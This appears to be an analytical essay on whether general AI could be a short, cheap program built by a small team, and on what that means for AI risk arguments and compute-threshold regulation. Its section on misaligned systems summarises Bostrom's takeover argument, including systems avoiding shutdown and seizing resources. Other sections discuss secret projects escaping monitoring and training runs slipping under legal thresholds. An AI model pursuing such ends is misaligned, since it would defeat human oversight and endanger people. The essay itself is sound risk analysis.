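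Researchers have to estimate how many computer operations would do the same work. Cotra's range for a single nerve cell, from a few thousand operations a second to over a million, gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 a second for the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated about 10^14 in 1998 by working out what a computer needs to match the retina and scaling up to the whole brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough with the right software. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

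A gaming card can perform a few times 10^14 operations a second, so Byrnes's guess that one card could run a human-level system is near the low end of the published range. His training figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is more optimistic. Thirty years of experience at 10^15 operations a second comes to about 10^24 FLOP, which is 50 times his figure and a hundredth of the largest training runs of 2025. Even at 10^14 operations a second, his figure would cover only about six years.

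Storage is a further problem for the single card. At one byte each, Carmack's upper figure of 100 trillion connections would take 100 terabytes, while a high-end gaming card has about 24 to 32 gigabytes. For a program to fit on the card, it would have to need thousands of times less storage than the brain uses. Language models make this somewhat more plausible, since they store more facts than any person knows and have far fewer weights than the brain has connections. But the large DeepSeek model still wouldn't fit on the card.

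Another objection is that the brain may need little computation only because evolution did much of it in advance. Hutter suggested in 2003 that evolution's enormous computation could have put something into our genes that guides human reasoning and that nobody could quickly derive from a simple definition of intelligence. In Bennett's terms, the genome would be short but deep. A few bits can store the result of a long search, as Strassen's method shows. A program without such results would be shorter than the brain's but would have to rediscover them while it ran, so a very short program might need more computation than a somewhat longer one.

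The brain estimates also depend on engineers finding software about as efficient as the brain's. AIXI shows that programs for general intelligence can be vastly less efficient, and the first one people find may need much more computation than the best possible one.

A system would prove Byrnes right if it learned from scratch with no more than about 10^23 FLOP and then did the range of work that people do, including jobs that nobody had prepared it for. Training it on a larger model's outputs would not count, because it already takes little compute to copy a model that took a lot to train. A failed attempt would not refute him, because a better program might exist. Even proof that the brain performs 10^17 operations a second would show only that the brain's own method takes a lot of compute.

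Researchers could settle part of the dispute about the transformer now by training the learning programs of 2018 and 2026 on each year's data, at several scales up to 10^23 FLOP. This would show how much of the saving comes from the program. At $3 an hour for an H100, each of the largest runs would cost about $200,000.

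## Whether a small team could build it

Karpathy wrote microgpt by himself, while hundreds of people worked on GPT-4. Neither fact settles the team claim, because a small team can have an important idea, reproduce somebody else's published result, or build the first system with some new ability. The claim requires the last of these, since the first group to build AGI will have nobody to copy.

Small groups came up with many of the ideas behind language models. The paper that introduced Adam has two authors, those on layer normalisation and on attention for translation have three each, the one on residual connections has four, and the transformer paper has eight.

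Small groups are also good at reproducing known results. Seven years after GPT-2, Karpathy's nanochat matches it for $73. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and a few colleagues reproduced the effect on a number puzzle for about $30, starting from a small model that Alibaba had trained.

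Copying a larger model takes more work. *OPT* (2022) describes an attempt by Susan Zhang and 18 colleagues, mostly at Meta, to match GPT-3 two years after OpenAI published its design. They used 992 chips, and hardware failures forced them to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in two months.

### How many people the large models took

The reports on five well-known models give a rough idea of how many people built each one. The reports are OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and Google's report on Gemini 2.5.

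| Model | Year of report | Authors or contributors | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 280 | about 2 × 10^25 (outside estimate) |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | more than 500 | 4 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 200 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | more than 3,000 | not published |

These lists do not all count contributors the same way. DeepSeek's includes data annotators and business staff, and Google's is so long that it probably includes many people who contributed briefly or indirectly. None of them shows how long anyone worked. Still, GPT-4's list is nine times as long as GPT-3's, while GPT-4 used roughly 70 times the computation, so the number of people grew much more slowly than the computation.

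### What they all do

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 credits people by job. The pretraining leaders included people in charge of supercomputing, finding and processing data, training speed, checking that the hardware calculated correctly, and keeping the system running. Other groups worked on images, long texts, reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment. Writing the learning program was only a small part of this work.

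Reliability shows why larger runs need more people. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. At that rate there was one interruption for every

16,384 × 54 / 419 ≈ 2,100 chip-days.

A group training on ten chips could therefore expect to wait about seven months for its first interruption. It wouldn't need software that detects a failed chip, saves the work and restarts thousands of machines, or engineers to write that software. Meta automated most of its restarts, and its staff had to intervene substantially only three times, but building that automation took a lot of engineering.

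Preparing the data takes a different kind of work. Meta's researchers wrote their own software to extract text from web pages, trained other models to recognise good documents, and removed any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Each rule adds little code, but somebody has to think of it, try it and check what it deletes.

After pretraining, people write example answers, rank the model's answers and build tests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the writing and ranking for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. It also hired more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4.

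OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company improves a model. Researchers devise a change, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test the change at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the change to a main training run if it works. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. A small team would need people who can cover every step, though one person can do several if the system is small enough.

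### Staff cost less than computers

Frontier AI companies are now much larger than the teams behind those early papers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's stock-market filing. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

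Those totals include selling the models and running them for customers, so they overstate what research costs. Epoch AI broke down the costs of two smaller Chinese developers. MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Halving staff costs would have reduced total expenses by about 8% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, so a company like these could have a small team and still be expensive to run.

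Most research compute goes to experiments and other development work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
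| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments' share of the actual FLOP may be smaller, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, as jobs fail and researchers stop to find bugs. The estimates for individual models are also uncertain. Hailuo 02, a video model that accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

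Denain and Wu also used the figures to look for signs that followers have an easier job. A follower can read the leader's papers, train on its model's answers, or learn that something is possible and stop trying alternatives. It should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, fits this prediction. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

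### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best example of a fairly small organisation that came close to the frontier. It had roughly 200 employees when it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and by its own tests the model was about as good as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Its engineers developed new ways to store the keys and values of attention in much less memory, spread tokens evenly among the parts of the network, and train a very large model with 8-bit numbers.

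The final run used 2,048 chips for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek valued this at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour, and many news reports took that to be the price of building the model. DeepSeek says in its technical report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at the three companies above, the full cost would have been about $25 million to $58 million. This estimate still assumes that DeepSeek rented chips only when it needed them. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022.

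At DeepSeek, a couple of hundred skilled people did work that other companies employ thousands to do. But they were following OpenAI, which had already shown that a model of that quality was possible, and they had a wealthy owner. A company of 200 is much larger than the team in a basement that Yudkowsky described, though it is just within the range he allowed in 2021.

### One author and seven million weights

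Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, wrote *Less is More* (2025) alone. The paper introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights, about 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3. She tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

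The model reaches an answer by repeatedly revising a draft. It starts with the puzzle, a draft answer and a list of numbers that serves as working notes. A two-layer network updates the notes six times, then uses them to correct the draft. The model repeats this cycle many times with the same weights, so a small network can carry out a long calculation.

It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% in the harder second version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 37% and 5%. Training took about three days on four H100s, which would cost less than $1,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. This is strong evidence that one person can still find a much more efficient method for a particular kind of problem.

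It is much weaker evidence that one person could build AGI. The Tiny Recursive Model can't read or hold a conversation, and it learns ARC-AGI by training on the example grids of the same puzzles it will have to solve, in many rotated and recoloured versions. Gemini had no such training for each puzzle and could also write software. Another large language model of the time, Grok 4, scored higher than both, with 67% and 16%. Jolicoeur-Martineau also built on earlier work by simplifying the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which a small company called Sapient Intelligence had published a few months before.

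### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised its first $1 billion when it had about ten employees. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a company like his has enough computing power to find a new approach. AlexNet, the 2012 image network he helped create that made deep learning popular, used two GPUs. The experiments in the transformer paper used at most 64, which he thought were equivalent to about two of today's. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did not need an extraordinary amount of computing power either, he said. In his view, computing power determines who wins when everyone pursues the same approach, but finding a different approach takes much less of it.

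The record mostly supports Sutskever on having ideas. Barnett's catalogue suggests that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the improvements he studied. But Sutskever was counting the chips in individual successful experiments, which leaves out the other experiments people ran and the work of turning an idea into a leading system. AlexNet was both a new idea and the best system of its kind, because in 2012 a few days on two gaming cards was a large training run for a neural network. The transformer needed thousands of times more computation before anyone knew it could do much more than translate.

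Sutskever also told Patel that the gap between his company and its rivals is smaller than it looks. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by then, and the larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers and on staff who build and sell products. But the gap was large even without those costs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI put the projected figure for 2025 at about $9 billion, three times what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

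Safe Superintelligence had not released a product at the time of the interview, and it reportedly had about 20 employees that year. It has few people but a lot of money, so its success would support only half of what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2011.

Carmack's Keen Technologies is closer to a small team, with $20 million and a handful of researchers. In 2025 Carmack demonstrated a robot that watches an Atari game through a camera, moves a real joystick and learns as it plays. This tests whether a program can cope with the delays and errors of the physical world, which ordinary simulations leave out. The research is serious, but playing Atari games is far from doing the range of work that people do. Sutton, the company's best-known researcher, left in July 2026.

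### Cheap runs would help small teams

The staff and money a project needs depend heavily on how much computation it takes to test an idea properly. A small company that rented 100 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each would spend $2.6 million and, at 40% of the chips' peak speed, get about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

If training a human-level system takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, as Byrnes's figures imply, the company can run about 60 full-size tests in a year. It can also skip most of the engineering that large clusters require, because each test needs only a few chips. If training takes 10^26 FLOP, the same chips would need about 80 years for a single test. The company would then have to rely on small experiments and hope that their results carry over to larger ones.

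Cheap tests would help large companies too. At the same price and speed, $9 billion buys 4 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 200,000 tests of 2 × 10^22 FLOP each. The large company can always run about 3,400 times as many tests as the small one, however much computing power each test needs. But this advantage matters less when tests are cheap, because researchers run out of promising ideas before they run out of computing power. If there are only 60 good ideas to try, a company that can afford 200,000 tests is hardly better off than one that can afford 60.

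Whether a small team could build the program therefore depends more on what it costs to run than on how long it is. A small team couldn't afford to develop even a 200-line program if each serious test cost $200 million, but it might be able to develop one of 100,000 lines if each test cost $40,000.

### Whether AI can replace the missing staff

In 2011 Yudkowsky expected that a small team's AI would take over the engineering by improving itself. AI agents now do part of the research inside the large companies, which is a milder development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to The Rundown AI's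 *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

Agents can already do some of the work that would otherwise require a larger team. OpenAI wrote in its September report that its staff find them excellent at fixing problems with its research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix failed experiments, but fewer people came as agents improved, and one team stopped holding them. Yet in the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning also made up very little of the agents' output.

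In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best AI agents. By that judgement, six people with agents are worth ten without. The Rundown AI also reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the most useful evidence.

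If doubling a team's staff doubled its speed, a 1.9-fold speedup would let about half as many people keep up the old pace. Doubling a team usually less than doubles its speed, so agents may replace more than half the staff. But a reduction of half or two-thirds would not bring GPT-4's 280 contributors down to five. The reduction would have to be much larger, and it might become so, since the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

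Agents may also start to supply ideas. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgement. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

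The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI labour a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, up from somewhat over $600 in mid-August. This fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day is $600,000 a year per researcher. A team of 20 working this way would pay $12 million a year, so the $20 million that Keen raised would last about 20 months, with nothing left for salaries or experiments. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, because it doesn't pay the profit margin that outside customers do.

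Agents also create more experiments to run. In August, OpenAI researchers who run experiments ran a record number on average, though the company also had much more compute by then. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Anthropic's plans are further evidence of this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, which the company says it needs to keep up with its rivals. He puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic expects AI to do much of its research, yet it is preparing to spend far more on computers and, so far, is also hiring people quickly.

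A handful of people might therefore build AGI one day with agents doing most of the work, even if training and experiments still cost billions of dollars. Yudkowsky and Carmack would then be right about the number of people, but the team would need the budget of a very large company. A group with a few million dollars could do it only if training were also cheap. Such a group could already rent agents to do much of the programming and run dozens of full-size tests a year.

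## Which arguments about AI risk depend on which claim

Much of the early writing about danger from AI assumed something like Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement", a general intelligence that a small team could build and run cheaply. If the program turns out to be short but expensive to run, only some of those arguments fail. The table lists the claims each argument depends on. A misaligned system is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

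| Argument | Length | Discovery | Running cost | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missing insight causes a sudden jump | Only the missing part must be short | No, the insight must be hard to find | Must be low compared with the hardware already available | No |
| Automated research causes a sudden jump | No | No | No | No |
| A private project succeeds unseen | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A misaligned system is dangerous once built | No | No | No | No |
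| Laws based on training compute miss dangerous systems | No | No | Yes | No |

### One missing insight

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard analysis of a sudden jump in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human ability to one far beyond it, and wrote the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

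Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from the project's staff and the outside world. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself starts to supply most of it.

In one of Bostrom's examples, people outside the system supply a constant effort c, and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to the system's intelligence I. Before the crossover, I grows at the rate c × I, and Bostrom chooses c so that I doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, the system adds effort equal to I, and the rate becomes (c + I) × I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months and the one after that less than five. The formula gives infinite intelligence 18 months after the crossover. Bostrom knew that physical limits would prevent this, and MIRI's *Davis on AI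 capability and motivation* notes that he offered his equations "for illustration only". The equations show that growth could be explosive if recalcitrance keeps falling, but they don't show that it will.

One situation in Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance closely resembles the basement story. Programmers have everything they need for human-level AI except one insight, which eludes them for a long time. When someone has it, the system might go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

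A sudden jump in capability from finding one missing insight doesn't require the whole program to be short. The program could run to ten million lines, as long as the missing part can be described briefly to someone who already has the rest. If the discovery claim is true, such a jump is less likely, because somebody would probably find the insight while computers were still weak and the other parts unfinished. The system would then improve gradually as they did.

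The jump also requires spare hardware. Bostrom pointed out that if a project's system runs on a personal computer, the project could make the system thousands of times larger for a million dollars, while a project that already needs a supercomputer could not. Byrnes's scenario easily meets this condition, since he expects in *Foom & Doom 1* that when the new kind of AI arrives, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human level and speed.

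For the jump to be local, one group also has to stay ahead. A lead is harder to keep if the length claim is true, because a short insight is easy to copy once it leaks, although short ideas can stay secret for years. British government cryptographers knew two of the central methods of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. Even a short lead might be enough. In another of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the leader reaches superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

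*Superintelligence 6*, the notes and comments of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, contains a good objection to the missing-insight case. One commenter wrote that a last insight rarely transforms a large project, and that the same case could be made about any technology. In another comment, a reader questioned Bostrom's idea that a human-level AI could quickly improve by reading a whole library, because its developers would surely have given it the library earlier, while teaching it to read.

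Language models support the second objection. Developers trained them on much of the web, using some of the largest computers in the world, long before they could do useful research. The gains from that data and computing power have therefore already been made and can't contribute to a sudden jump later. A different kind of AI that needed far less computation could still produce a sudden jump, but the argument would then depend on Byrnes's estimate of the hardware required.

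### Automated research with a lot of computation

Bostrom's ratio can also become large because effort grows, even if recalcitrance is high. Byrnes expects a sharp jump because recalcitrance will be low once researchers have the right kind of AI. He contrasts this with the view of many researchers who expect language models to lead to superintelligence. They think that improvement will get steadily harder, but that the effort AI systems supply will grow even faster.

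This second route does not depend on any of the four claims. The program could be long, the search for it could take decades, and a company could spend billions of dollars running it. The route depends instead on how much of the research AI can do. According to the reading-group notes, most tools contribute little to their own improvement. If Google made searching 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their hours on searches, they would save only 0.05% of their working time. AI agents contribute much more. They complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's researchers give them, although people still choose most of the tasks.

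More effort doesn't always bring faster progress. According to the same notes, public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, with surprisingly little visible effect on several measures of the technology. In AI research, a shortage of computation for experiments may limit progress.

Forethought considers how fast algorithms would improve if computation stopped growing. It calculates from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that the efficiency of language-model training doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025. If all training had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled only about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from switching to the transformer. This makes an explosion driven by software alone look less likely. But Forethought adds that much larger training runs might reveal improvements that nobody can detect today, so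 a company that first built far bigger data centres might find many at once.

A jump of this kind would probably happen inside one of a few very large companies. It could still surprise the public, but governments would at least know which facilities to monitor.

### A project that nobody notices

The argument that a private group could build general intelligence unnoticed depends on the program being both cheap to run and within reach of a small team. Thousands of chips require suppliers, electricity and a lot of money, and a large staff is hard to keep quiet. The argument doesn't depend on the program being easy to find, because a small group could work unnoticed for 30 years.

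Bostrom thought that a small team or even a lone programmer might succeed if the system were simple and depended on getting a few basic principles right. He inferred how small the team could be from how short the program would be, without accounting for the cost of the experiments.

He also thought that governments could watch the field fairly well. AI research takes only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and paper, but most capable researchers can be traced through their papers, conference talks and degrees. A secret project could pose as ordinary software development. Skilled people would have to study its code to expose it, and they could check only a small number of suspects this way.

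Byrnes thinks progress towards the new kind of AI depends on researchers who try ideas on toy models and publish the results online, where anyone can read them but few people would see why they matter. He also expects no commercial release before superintelligence. A project with tiny computing bills has little need for early revenue, and its engineers would do better to improve the system than to turn it into a product. If each serious test cost $200 million, the project would need investors, who would want to see results.

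A state could hide a much larger project. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that large secret government facilities for AI probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments recognise what is at stake. Such a project would not depend on the program being within reach of a small team or running on little compute.

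### A misaligned system

Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could be catastrophic concerns what happens after somebody has built one. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, lists three premises. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's capability does not determine its ultimate goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The third premise is that a superintelligence would be able to take control of the Earth's resources, including people.

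These premises apply equally to a system trained on a gaming card and to one that took 3,000 people and 10^28 FLOP, because none of them concerns the program's length, the time it took to find, its running cost or the size of the team. People who reject the basement story therefore need a separate answer to this argument, such as evidence that training reliably gives AI systems the goals their developers intend.

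In MIRI's own recent work, Scher and colleagues make the same point. They worry mainly about systems built with today's expensive methods. Training sets hundreds of billions of weights automatically, and nobody can edit those weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal. The length claim matters a little here, because the less engineers write by hand, the more of the system's behaviour comes from training. But a long, hand-written program could also have the wrong goal.

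The four claims affect how much warning people would get. Byrnes thinks that by the time the new kind of AI he expects could help make AI safe, it would need only a little more work to become superintelligent. If he is right, researchers would have to finish most of their safety work while the technology still looked unimportant. If every improvement took months and required a large data centre, they could study weaker systems first, although they would still have to use the time well.

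### Laws that count computation

Legislators have mostly assumed that dangerous AI will take a lot of compute to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless its developer can show otherwise. The count includes compute used for steps such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Act's *Recital 111* describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities when the law took effect.

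California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws.

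The revenue test depends on the team claim being false. A well-funded company with no product to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence in late 2025, could afford a 10^26 FLOP training run and still avoid the heavier duties.

The case for compute thresholds depends on the running-cost claim being false. Byrnes's figures imply a run of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the Californian one. Because tens of thousands of groups could afford such a run, he thinks it would be only slightly useful for governments to know where the large data centres are and what they are running.

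Capable models already fall below these lines. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used less than a third of the European threshold.

Both laws allow for change. The European Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or hardware (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). It can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions. The legislature also stated in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws.

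These provisions should work if progress is gradual, but not if the method changes suddenly. The Commission can't easily assess a model it has never heard of, and Byrnes expects the kind of AI he describes to have no users before it becomes superintelligent. Legislators could lower the threshold to 10^22 FLOP in advance, but that is a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the law would cover many harmless models.

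### Limits on chips and on research

MIRI's draft treaty uses much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards.

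These thresholds work well against training that needs a lot of compute. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they could perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP in about five weeks, so on Byrnes's figures, a group could train a brain-like AI with too few chips to be monitored. The run would legally need approval, but inspectors would have to find out about it by some means other than monitoring chips.

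Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. They give three reasons. First, Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year, so the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring falls at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, that threshold would fall to the power of an ordinary home computer in about four years. Second, some improvements arrive suddenly, as the transformer did. Third, an approach other than deep learning might need far less computation, and they acknowledge that their agreement "would not be robust to" its success.

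The treaty would restrict work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many locations, and on methods that greatly increase general ability or greatly reduce the computation it requires. It would still allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They compare it to existing controls on nuclear research, but admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments don't yet have the political will to do it.

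Byrnes thinks a ban on playing with toy models and publishing the results is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers he fears most, because they can present their work as a safer alternative. If a general intelligence program would need little computing power to run, the treaty depends mostly on the part that is hardest to enforce.

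### How much time a limit could buy

A temporary limit on compute can still be useful. MIRI presents its treaty as a way to gain time for safety research and international cooperation. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. Under a cap of 10^24, nobody could reach it until better methods had cut the compute needed a hundredfold. That would take about four years at the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues use, two years at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, and almost 18 years at Byrnes's estimate of 30% a year for the core learning algorithm.

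The cap might also slow the improvements. Forethought argues that if most of them help only in large training runs, a hard cap would work better than MIRI assumes, and there would be less need to ban research. It calculates that efficiency doubles every 13 months when training is held at 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, a hundredfold saving would take about seven years. The treaty's cap is a million times higher than 10^18 FLOP, so it would allow more progress. Barnett also found that about half of the improvements he studied would have been possible under a cap at GPT-2's level, which suggests that research would continue.

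The reverse policy, slowing algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow, looks weaker because larger runs would make the best algorithms easier to find. *AI 2040*, a proposal that Forethought discusses, takes this approach and would let runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035.

How much time a limit gains also depends on who accepts it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, China would catch up in about six months, and that if both stopped, the next country would take perhaps two years to catch up. But if Byrnes is right about the hardware, a cap on large training runs would gain almost no time once the method was public, because no country would need a large training run to use it.
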